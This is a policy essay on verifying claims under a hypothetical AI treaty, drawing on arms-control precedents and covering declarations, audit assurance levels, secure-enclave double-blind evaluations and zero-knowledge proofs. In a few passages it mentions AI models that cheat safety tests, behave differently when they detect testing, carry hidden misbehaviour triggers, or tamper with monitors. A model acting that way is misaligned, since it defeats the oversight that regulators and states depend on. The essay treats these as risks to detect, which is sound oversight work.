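A state can complete the form and still leave out important information. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union filed returns that omitted the biological weapons programme it was running, the largest in history. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme only in 1992.

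Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. The objection was at least partly sound. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a small laboratory is easy to hide, so an inspector might learn a great deal about a company without learning much about any weapon. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. The members have still not agreed on a verification system.

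### The OECD's chemical safety tests

One regime covers safety tests rather than weapons. Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, regulators want to know, for example, whether it causes cancer or kills fish. Until the 1980s, a company often had to repeat the same animal tests for each country. In 1981, a binding decision by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ended most of this duplication. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test methods and its principles of good laboratory practice, regulators in the others must accept the data.

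Good laboratory practice is a set of rules about records and responsibility. The laboratory writes a plan before a study begins, makes one person responsible for the whole study, and keeps the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. A separate unit within the laboratory checks that staff follow the plan. Government inspectors typically visit every two or three years and audit selected studies. Teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors' work about once a decade.

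The rules are a response to fraud. In 1976 American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had been inventing results. A court later convicted three of its former managers. A determined laboratory can still commit fraud between inspections without being caught, but laboratories have a strong reason to comply because regulators can refuse data from any that fail an inspection. The OECD estimates that the system also saves governments and industry a combined total of more than €300 million a year.

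Under this system, governments must accept each other's data but can draw their own conclusions from it. A French regulator, for example, must accept an American cancer study of a chemical but may still ban the chemical. An AI treaty could likewise require state B to accept M's score but not A's opinion that M was safe.

Two features would be hard to copy. Regulators still receive confidential business information, normally as part of the full study. The test methods are also public, which does little harm because knowing them does not help a company make a chemical less poisonous, but the questions on a biological-weapons test have to stay secret. The system also runs mostly among countries on good terms. Several non-members, including India and Brazil, take part, but as of 2025 China did not.

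### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

New START inspectors counted objects under covers and assumed they were warheads. This assumption was safe enough, since a state gains nothing by counting a dummy towards its limit. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, however, a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors could expose a dummy by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement of a real warhead would reveal secrets of its design.

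Engineers usually address this problem with an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a result, such as a green or red light. Some of these devices test for general attributes, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead, called a template. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an attribute device to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It tested a plutonium weapon component for six properties and displayed only whether the component had each one.

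Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it will secretly store the measurement, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the box. If the host builds the device, the inspector will be suspicious, and if the inspector builds it, the host will not let it leave the site afterwards. A partial remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The designers also keep the electronics as simple as possible, so there are fewer places to hide anything. A modern AI chip, with tens of billions of transistors, is too complex to give the same assurance.

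Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around the problem in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). In their design, no device ever records the secret, so no barrier has to protect it. The protocol compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides believe to be genuine:

1. The inspector picks the reference at random from missiles in service, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies. From then on, both sides guard it.
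2. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. These are tubes of gel in which passing neutrons create bubbles that stay in place. The host starts each tube with some bubbles already in it, choosing the number so that a genuine warhead would bring the total to an agreed figure.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead under test.
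4. A machine fires neutrons through each object. How many reach a given tube depends on the material in the way.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the two objects match and the host has been honest, every tube shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose that at one position in the array, the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to be counted. The host puts in 700 bubbles beforehand, and the inspector counts about 1,000 at the end. The inspector knows neither the 700 nor the 300, so he learns nothing about the warhead from the count. The random variation, about 32 either way, doesn't help him either, because the host builds the same kind of randomness into the starting numbers.

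Now suppose the object is a fake that lets 420 neutrons through. The total comes to 1,120, well outside the normal variation. The host might try to hide this by preparing one set of tubes with only 580 bubbles, so that the fake also reaches 1,000. But the host does not know where the inspector will put that set. If it goes behind the reference, the total there will be only 880. The host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and a less than one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping it in all ten rounds.

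The secrecy holds only if the host prepares the tubes correctly. If a genuine warhead is slightly out of position, or a tube has the wrong starting number, the totals will deviate and may reveal something about the design. The comparison also requires a genuine reference warhead. If the host put a fake in service and the inspector chose it as the reference, identical fakes would pass every round.

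Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested a method for verifying warheads at Princeton in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). They fired neutrons through patterns of small steel and aluminium cubes, and the bubble counts in their detectors showed whether two patterns matched without revealing the pattern. The experiment used no nuclear material, and no treaty has adopted the method.

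### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The logic of the warhead protocol applies well to AI. The host fixes the starting numbers before the inspector chooses, just as state A would commit to its records before state B picked which ones to check.

Software is much easier to compare than warheads. A hash can show in minutes that two files are identical, whereas the warhead protocol needs a neutron source and many careful measurements to establish a match. But a match is useful to a weapons inspector because the reference warhead is known to be genuine, and there is no reference model that both states know to be safe. B has to find out what M can do, which is more like an attribute test, though the attribute is much harder to measure than a mass of plutonium.

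A more basic difference is that models are easy to copy. New START could limit missiles because each one took months to build, had its own serial number and occupied a silo that satellites could see. A model with a trillion weights fits on a single drive, and A could make a second copy in an afternoon, so a limit on the number of copies would be nearly impossible to check. A could also never prove that it had deleted M, while both superpowers have proved many times that they had destroyed a missile. AI chips are the closest equivalent to missiles or plutonium among the things needed to build and run a large model.

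The reporting schedules would also be too slow for AI. A declaration every six months suits a missile that stays in service for decades, but a developer can retrain a model within days, or connect it to new tools without changing the weights. M's score from 1 March might be a poor guide to the version in use on 1 April. Some of the old regimes had faster reporting (New START required notice of many changes within about five days), but they dealt with far fewer changes.

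American and Russian missiles belonged to governments, but the chemical convention, nuclear safeguards and the OECD system all cover private companies, which makes private ownership a smaller obstacle to an AI treaty. AI companies have more to lose, however, because stolen model weights are a finished product. A chemical firm that lets an inspector see too much might lose one recipe, but it would still have its factories, and a competitor would need factories of its own to use the recipe.

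The hardest difference to overcome is that little of the activity an AI treaty would cover is visible from outside. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told ABC News that American intelligence could tell without Russia's help whether Russia was breaking the treaty. Washington therefore lost only some of its confidence when the inspections stopped. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. Managed access, as used in chemical weapons inspections, would not help either, because it lets the host log off the computers that an AI inspector would need to examine. If A stopped cooperating with an AI treaty, B would have much less other evidence of whether A was complying.

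## Which claims should a treaty require?

Little of what happens in a data centre is visible from outside, so state B would learn about model M mainly from what the treaty required state A to tell it. No governments have agreed on a list of required claims. Researchers and engineers have suggested several, but they disagree about whether B most needs to know how A trained M, how M performs on tests, or what A's chips are doing now.

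### Three lists of candidates

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed processor that would sit beside each AI chip and produce checkable statements about what the chip had done. When a company released a model, it could use these statements to prove how much computation and data went into the model, how many weights it has, and whether it was trained on particular kinds of data. The company could also prove how much reinforcement learning the model received, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good answers. Finally, it could prove which tests it ran, at which points in training, and with what results.

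Baker and colleagues list rules instead of facts. A developer would have to test its models regularly, add safeguards in proportion to the risks it found, and stop developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not manage. Another rule, meant for agreements to share the benefits of AI, requires that the answers a foreign user receives come from the model the developer names.

The shortest list comes from a hardware engineering firm, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It followed a request on 28 July 2026 by leading figures at the major AI developers, who wanted the US government to support tools for pacing the automation of AI development. Amodo gives three examples:

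- Certain chips are doing only inference, which means running finished models and training none.
- The model on certain chips, perhaps one that a company uses for its own AI research, has passed certain tests.
- Training is following agreed code and data.

Amodo calls the list "not canonical" and wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

Aarne and Petrie's claims are mostly about a model's history, while Amodo's are about chips in operation and so suit an agreement to slow down. Under Baker and colleagues' rules, a bad score would oblige A to act. Baker and colleagues leave out the general cybersecurity of AI companies, whereas Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that refuse to pass weights to unapproved hardware. Of the three, only Aarne and Petrie discuss proving that an incident took place. If A warned that a model had tried to cheat its safety tests, B might suspect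 A of trying to trick it into slowing down, so the warning wouldn't have much effect without evidence.

These lists, with dates and sites added, give eleven candidates.

| Claim | Decision it would inform | How B could check it | What it reveals | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training run used a stated amount of computation | Whether the treaty covers M | Replaying parts of the run; compute accounting, which compares declared uses with what the chips could have done | A's spending and ambitions | Better methods can make a smaller run just as dangerous |
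| The run took place at this site on these dates | Where and when to check | Chip records; inspections | A's pace and the location of its chips | A may have done part of the work elsewhere |
| Code and data stayed within agreed limits | Whether A used banned methods or data | Automated review inside a sealed facility | Little, if B sees only the verdict | A small amount of banned data may be enough to do harm |
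| M received a stated amount of reinforcement learning | Whether M needs new tests | Training records | Part of A's training recipe | The amount does not show what M learned |
| A ran these tests at these stages | Whether testing came before use | Dated, signed records | A's release schedule | The tests may have been weak |
| M scored below the limit | Whether A may use or release M | Running the agreed test on the declared weights | M's ability in a dangerous field | Poor testing can hide what M can do |
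| These safeguards are switched on | Whether the public may use M | Sampling M's inputs and outputs | Clues to getting around the safeguards | Some users may have a version without them |
| The weights are only on approved hardware | Whether thieves could obtain M | Chip-level locks; inspections | Where to attack | One overlooked copy is enough |
| The model in use is the model tested | Whether the test result still applies | Comparing fingerprints | Which models serve which users | New tools can change what the same weights can do |
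| These chips run inference only | Whether a pause in training is holding | Monitoring traffic; replaying samples | How heavily A uses its models | Models can still do AI research or write training data |
| A serious incident happened as described | Whether others should take precautions | Signed logs | Weaknesses in M or in A's controls | A may report some incidents and hide others |

The size of a training run is among the claims most often proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that five include reports on the use of computing power. But a developer can also keep training an existing model, so the treaty must define which computation counts. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets one threshold for monitoring training runs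 and a separate ceiling for further training of existing models.

Under a strict version of the claim about code in the same draft, developers above the monitoring threshold could use only techniques on an approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could review the code and pass on only the findings that matter for compliance. Scher warns that inspectors would have to make sure the review happened every time and that nobody could fool the reviewer. Where technical evidence is missing, he also suggests statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, which would make a lie harder to organise.

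### How much detail should B receive?

Suppose the biological-weapons test, T, has 400 questions and an agreed limit of 50%, and M answers 164 correctly, or 41%. A could report the result as a pass or fail, a band, a score with its uncertainty, or a full report.

B would learn from a pass that M is below 50%, which is enough to decide whether A has kept to the limit. But B could not tell whether M scored 41% or 49%. If M's predecessor scored 22%, the next model might well exceed the limit, and B would have no warning. A band, such as "between 40% and 50%", would give B that warning without revealing A's exact rate of progress.

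A score is more useful with its margin of error. With 400 questions, the usual 95% margin is about five percentage points either way, so M's true level is probably between 36% and 46%. The treaty must specify whether the limit applies to the score or to the top of the margin. If it applies to the top, M may answer at most 180 questions (45%) correctly. The program that runs the test could do this calculation and still report only "pass" or "fail".

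B also needs to know what a fail would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives an example in which a score below 60%, the level of human novices, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has them and calls for further testing. A fail on a test like this should therefore lead to more tests rather than an accusation. The two sides should also set the threshold before the test, so that neither can adjust it to suit the score.

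A full report would add sample questions and answers, the grading method and the developer's reasoning. B could then judge whether the test was sound, but it would also learn much more about M. For routine declarations between rivals, a pass-or-fail result that allows for the margin of error is probably enough, with a band for models close to the limit.

### When should A report?

Before training, A can declare only a plan, such as the run's size and site, the methods and the tests that will follow. Declaring the tests in advance is still useful, because A could not later drop one that went badly. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared go further and require an authority's approval before training. A would object to B learning months in advance what A was building.

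During training, A can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Baker and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals of computation or performance. If the interval were 10²⁶ operations, A would test M three times during its 90-day run, roughly every 29 days. This would give B early warning of a dangerous ability. However, a checkpoint may do worse than the finished model, because the last stages of training often make a model better at using what it has learned.

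After training, A's developer may use M internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, so the main deadline should come before internal use. A second test before release would still make sense, especially if A plans to publish the weights.

If chips that can produce trustworthy evidence are scarce, Aarne and Petrie would use them only to test the finished model. They think this would provide much of the reassurance of monitoring the whole training run, with far fewer chips.

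Because a model can change within days of a test, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They would assess things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or an incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would continuously monitor settings that change quickly. A treaty following this approach would require a new declaration when M changes, as well as on scheduled dates.

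### What makes a result interpretable?

A score of 41% means little unless B knows how A obtained it. McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to refine their standard's 28 criteria, several of which are essential for a treaty.

The first few claims identify the test and the model. B needs the version of the test, the number of questions and the form of the answers. The form matters because a model can sometimes guess a multiple-choice answer that it could not have written itself. B also needs the exact version of the model, since developers often keep several versions.

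Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance out of a model. It can include better instructions, extra training, or tools such as a search engine. Without a description of this effort, B cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers.

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 10% figure suits tasks where a mistake ruins the work, and the 65% figure suits tasks where the user can easily see which attempt succeeded.

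A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on T even if it could answer them, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state which safeguards were active. A should switch safeguards off to measure what malicious people could do with M, and leave them on to measure what ordinary users could get from it.

B must also know how closely the assessor could examine the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, assessors can only ask the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings. De facto white-box access lets them run any analysis without being able to copy the weights, and white-box access gives them everything, including the weights. Deeper access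 may help assessors find a hidden trigger for misbehavior that ordinary questions would probably miss. De facto white-box access would suit a treaty best, because it allows a thorough examination without handing over M.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends that reports estimate the difference between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. M scored nine points below the limit, so if it would score more than nine points higher in ordinary use, the claim would be true only of the test, and A would have to withdraw it for ordinary use. If nobody can estimate the difference, the report should list it as undetermined and specify what further evidence would determine it.

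Some of these details are dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave them out of a public report if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, confirmed that it had seen them. Under a treaty, both states would have to trust that body.

### How sure does B need to be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
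|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, by asking it questions, and a few internal documents, usually over a few weeks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; secret training runs; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2: moderate | Several systems, with some view of their workings, plus sample records and staff interviews, over months | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
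| 3: high | All models and records, with continuous monitoring, over years | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| 4: very high | The same, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which B cannot assume about A. Brundage and colleagues describe level 4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that cooperation between the United States and China might require it, but they considered it infeasible when they wrote. The American and British tests of unreleased models in 2024 probably reached no higher than level 1.

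The scale doesn't fit a treaty perfectly, because it was built for audits of whole companies. At higher levels, auditors become more confident and also examine more of the company. To verify "M scored below the limit", B must be as suspicious as a level 4 auditor but can examine much less. It must rule out a switched model or a tampered test, but it doesn't need to interview A's staff about their safety culture. B needs a broader examination for claims about everything A has, such as "no other model exceeds the limit".

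Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that level 3 or 4 would cost several million dollars a year, while the largest AI projects cost billions. A would find it much harder to accept outside teams with full access to its developer's organisation than to accept the expense.

### A sample declaration

The following declaration is invented, and no government has made one like it. A sends it to B before anyone at A's developer uses M.

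| Item | What A declares | Evidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M, final weights of 2 April 2027 | Fingerprint of the weights, sent that day |
| Training | 3 January to 2 April 2027 at site 4; between 3 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations in total | Fingerprints of the training records; B chooses parts to replay |
| Reinforcement learning | Less than a fifth of the operations | The same records |
| Code and data | Only techniques on the agreed list; no banned data | A "pass" from the agreed review program |
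| Test | T, version 3; 400 short-answer questions that A has not seen | Fingerprint of the questions, fixed before training began |
| Limit | 50%, the average score of science graduates without laboratory training | Agreed by both states before training began |
| Conditions | Safeguards off; offline library and coding tools allowed; one attempt per question; two weeks of elicitation by B's specialists on practice questions | Signed log from the neutral data centre |
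| Assessor's access | B's program could run, analyse and retrain a copy of M, but could not export the weights | Program code that both states have inspected |
| Result | Below the limit, including the margin of error | Signed "pass" from the neutral data centre |
| Behaviour outside tests | Difference undetermined; A will test samples from ordinary use within 60 days | None yet |
| Use | Inside the company only, with filter F on | A's word |
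| Weights | Only at site 4 and the neutral data centre | Inspections of both sites; otherwise A's word |
| Incidents | None serious during training or testing | A's word |
| Validity | Six months, or until A changes the weights, tools or filter | A must report changes within five days |

The right-hand column matters because a single declaration can mix verified claims with unverified ones. B has strong evidence for the test result but almost none for the absence of incidents. Calling the whole declaration "verified" in a treaty would overstate the evidence for its weakest claims. The declaration also covers only one test of one model, and A does not claim that M is safe.

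### Narrow claims or full reports?

One reason to require only a short list of narrow claims is that a machine can check a claim without revealing secrets only if the claim is technically exact. Aarne and Petrie note that safety is a broad and disputed idea, and that states disagree, for example, about what counts as misinformation. A claim that a model scored below 50% on a particular test is exact enough, whereas a claim that a model's risks have been managed responsibly would lead to endless argument. Breaches are also easier to establish when claims are exact.

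Narrow claims would save engineering work too. According to Amodo, some verification tools can support several claims while others serve only one, so each claim added to the list may require years of development. The fewer things A has to prove, the less of its models, data and methods it has to expose during checking.

Supporters of fuller reports reply that every claim on a short list could be true and still give B the wrong picture. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this can happen:

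- A's developer has a riskier model than M, and nobody tested it.
- M's weights stay the same, but the developer gives it new tools or loosens a filter.
- M is harmless by itself, but becomes dangerous as part of a larger system that lets it carry out long tasks.
- The public version of M is well protected, but the weights sit on a poorly guarded server.

A developer might also train for the test. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Baker and colleagues, who favour precise rules, concede that a limit on computation or on a test score may not capture the harm governments want to prevent. An expert reading a full report might notice that the test was too easy or that the developer had ignored a warning.

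But a longer report may be no more reliable. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. Much of a full report would also be the developer's own judgments, which B could not verify. Between rivals, the short list is the better starting point, as long as it includes the claims needed to keep a test result from misleading. A should at least declare the size of the run, give the test result and its conditions, prove that the model in use is the one tested, and report any later changes. The treaty need not require the exact score or the amount of reinforcement learning at first, because these would reveal more about A's methods than they would help B decide.

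Narrow claims could address three of Brundage and colleagues' four problems. A could declare that it has no untested model above the threshold, that M's tools and filters have not changed, and that the weights are only on approved hardware. The first would be by far the hardest to prove. The fourth problem, the danger from larger systems, is harder to put into a claim because nobody can list every system that might include M. B could insist on a second run of T with M's usual tools and software attached, but A would have to repeat that run whenever the developer built M into something new.

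## How can a test result be proved without showing the model?

The best-supported line in state A's sample declaration is the signed "pass" on the biological-weapons test, T. Producing it requires a machine that holds both model M's weights and state B's questions, and that neither state can look inside. The usual proposal is a secure enclave. In 2026, Google and several partners used one to test a company's secret model on an outside body's secret questions, and they believe this was the first such test. No two rival governments are known to have checked each other this way, and enclaves have a serious weakness when the state being tested owns the machine.

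### The test on M, step by step

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave protects data from the computer's owner. The chip has a built-in key that signs its statements, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

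The chip also takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, from the operating system up to the test program, and signs the list. B can use the list only if it knows which software each fingerprint stands for. The code should therefore be public, and compiling it should always give the same file. B's engineers can then compile it themselves and compare the fingerprints. They would also check that the software has no remote login or other way for data to get out. The chip's lowest layer of software is normally closed source, so both states have to trust the manufacturer for it.

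With such a machine, the test on M could run as follows:

1. Before training begins, B sends A a fingerprint of T's 400 questions and the marking key. B can no longer switch to easier questions to push M over the limit.
2. On the day training ends, A sends B a fingerprint of M's weights.
3. Both states read and approve the test program. It puts each question to M once, marks the answers and prints "pass" if M gets no more than 180 right, which keeps M below the 50% limit even after allowing for the margin of error.
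4. One state starts the enclave. Each state sends it a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number, the software fingerprints and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number shows that the report is not an old recording.
5. Each state checks the report, then encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them. A sends the weights, and B sends the questions and the marking key.
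6. The enclave takes fingerprints of the files and stops if any of them differs from what A or B committed to.
7. M answers 164 questions correctly. The enclave prints "pass", and the chip signs a statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the program.
8. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys.

| Item | Does A see it? | Does B see it? |
|---|---|---|
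| M's weights | Yes | No |
| T's questions and marking key | No | Yes |
| The test program | Yes | Yes |
| M's answers | No | No |
| The number of correct answers | No | No |
| "Pass" | Yes | Yes |

Engineers call this arrangement mutual privacy, or mutual secrecy. It is harder when the code is secret too. A may not want to show B the program that runs M, because it contains trade secrets, but a hidden program could copy B's questions out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* suggests that A black out the sensitive parts while the enclave software guarantees that those parts call only approved functions, such as those that add or multiply tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere.

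The list prevents leaks, but A could still cheat by adding hidden arithmetic that makes M's answers worse. The signed statement should therefore include fingerprints of both the weights and the program that runs M. A would then have to use the same weakened program in its daily work or admit that it was using a program it had not tested.

The two weeks of elicitation in the sample declaration can't be done in a sealed run, because B's specialists have to see some of M's answers to learn how to get better ones. They could do this in an earlier session with less dangerous practice questions, and then add their best instructions to the test program. If the program also gives M extra training, the signed statement should include the fingerprint of the original weights and specify what the program did to them.

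### Is the tested model the one in use?

B wants to confirm that A trained, tested and now uses the same model. If the fingerprint from the last day of training matches the one the enclave computed, A tested the file it committed to. The match does not show that the file was produced by the 90-day run.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should also run in an enclave when it is in use. Before accepting questions from users, this enclave fetches the signed test result from a public log, takes a fingerprint of the model it has loaded and stops if the two don't match. Every answer then carries a signature tying it to the user's question, the model and the test result. A user who received a dangerous answer could take it to a regulator and prove which model had produced it. M is for internal use only, so A would have to give B the signatures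 from its own machines. These would show that those machines were running M, but not what A's other machines were doing.

A change to even one weight gives M a new fingerprint, and the old "pass" no longer applies. A can have the new version tested again, which costs little compared with training, and B can reuse its questions because the enclave has kept them secret. However, A could keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. *Double Blind Evals* mentions a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best result. Suppose A submits 20 slightly different versions of a model whose true level is exactly 50%. Each has about a 2.6% chance of scoring 45% or lower by luck. If luck affects each run independently, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.974²⁰, or about 40%. The treaty should therefore require a record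 of every attempt, including failures and runs that A broke off.

Developers also compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the models cheaper to run. A compressed copy of M would have a new fingerprint. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave can compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed file came from the original. They suggest that a test of the compressed model could then count as a valid approximation of a test of the full one.

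That would be risky in a treaty. In the paper's experiment, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while an uncompressed version answered 58.9%. The paper attributes the difference to the compression and to how much text the model could take in at once. On T, a difference of that size could turn a fail into a pass, so B should insist on testing the most capable version that A uses.

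### What the trials have shown

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial between a developer and a government institute, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud computer with an H100 chip. Each organisation supplied a real file and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test using only the mock files, and both organisations then reviewed the code before it ran on the real files.

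The institute could not see the model's weights. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model but not the questions themselves, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

However, neither organisation had a real secret at stake. The model was GPT-2, which has been public since 2019, and the test consisted of five entries from a public biology dataset. The trial was also not designed to hide the model's architecture (how its parts fit together). It showed that two organisations could agree on and run a joint test, but not that an enclave would protect something worth stealing. In April 2026, Harack wrote that the approach could be applied at scale immediately, but this trial alone was weak evidence for that claim.

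With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Governments would take much longer, since each would examine every line of the other's code for traps.

The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light commercial model whose weights are secret. AVERI, an auditing institute, tested it on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied these prompts from a reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore.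 According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

The participants published no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure, not the model. *Double Blind Evals* also acknowledges that AVERI had to trust Google. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering. Google owned the model and the cloud on which the test ran, and its services signed and checked the chip's report. AVERI accepted this, but under a treaty the same arrangement would mean that A owned the model, ran the machine and vouched for the result.

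AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's responses and graded them themselves, so more than a verdict left the enclave. M's answers to T would be too sensitive to share this way, so the grading would have to take place inside the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues provide the most detailed cost figures. They ran the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on three safety benchmarks, using 500 prompts from each. Their Amazon enclave could not use an AI chip, so all the computation ran on an ordinary processor.

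| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| AI chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10% but more than doubled the cost, because Amazon's system required a larger machine. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip, mostly because it used an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version built on AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use. Nvidia claims a much smaller penalty for its H100 chip, under 5% in speed. OpenMined cites that figure but did not measure it in its trials.

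Even the slow version would be affordable for occasional tests. If each of the 400 answers were 1,000 tokens long, completing T with this small model would cost about $23. M would cost far more to run, but still very little compared with training it.

### Can an enclave hold a frontier model?

Until recently, an enclave was too small for a model like M. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s, but Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not span several AI chips.

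According to its manufacturer, newer hardware has largely removed this limit. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a system in which a single protected area covers 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and the connections between them. NVIDIA claims that its protected systems reach up to 98% of normal speed. Even if each chip had only as much memory as an H100, the 72 together could hold 5.8 terabytes, almost three times what a trillion weights require. VentureBeat calls the NVL72 the first system to extend this protection across a whole rack, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that manufacturing has begun.

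One rack is probably enough to test M, though nobody seems to have published a test of this kind between two organisations. *Double Blind Evals* lists enclaves that span many machines as a next step. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model, and larger systems send more of them. One rack would be far too small to cover a training run on 100,000 chips.

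### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, B could check A's result on its own computers without trusting any chip of A's. To prove what a model did, A first turns the model's work into equations. Most of this work consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. If one small part of M multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by the weights 3 and 5 and adds the results, the equation is

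3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11.

A commits to the weights and to every intermediate number, then proves that all the equations hold without revealing the numbers. The proof works with whole numbers, so A has to round M's decimals, and B has to accept this rounded version as M. Some steps in a model are more complicated than adding and multiplying. For these, A can prove that each input and its output appear as a pair in a table agreed beforehand.

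B doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation to check it. Suppose A claims that multiplying table *X* by table *Y* gives table *Z*. B can choose a random list of numbers, *r*, and check whether

*X*(*Yr*) = *Zr*.

If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 10¹² individual multiplications, while the check takes about 3 × 10⁸. If any entry in *Z* is wrong and B draws *r* from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply related checks to the hidden numbers. Checking therefore takes little computation, but A has to do a great deal of cryptography to produce the proof.

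Researchers produced proofs for small image-recognition networks in 2021 and for large language models in 2024. One 2024 system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours per question, or some 320 days for all 400 questions on one machine. A could divide the work among hundreds of machines, and newer systems may be faster. But many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the proofs would take much longer. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

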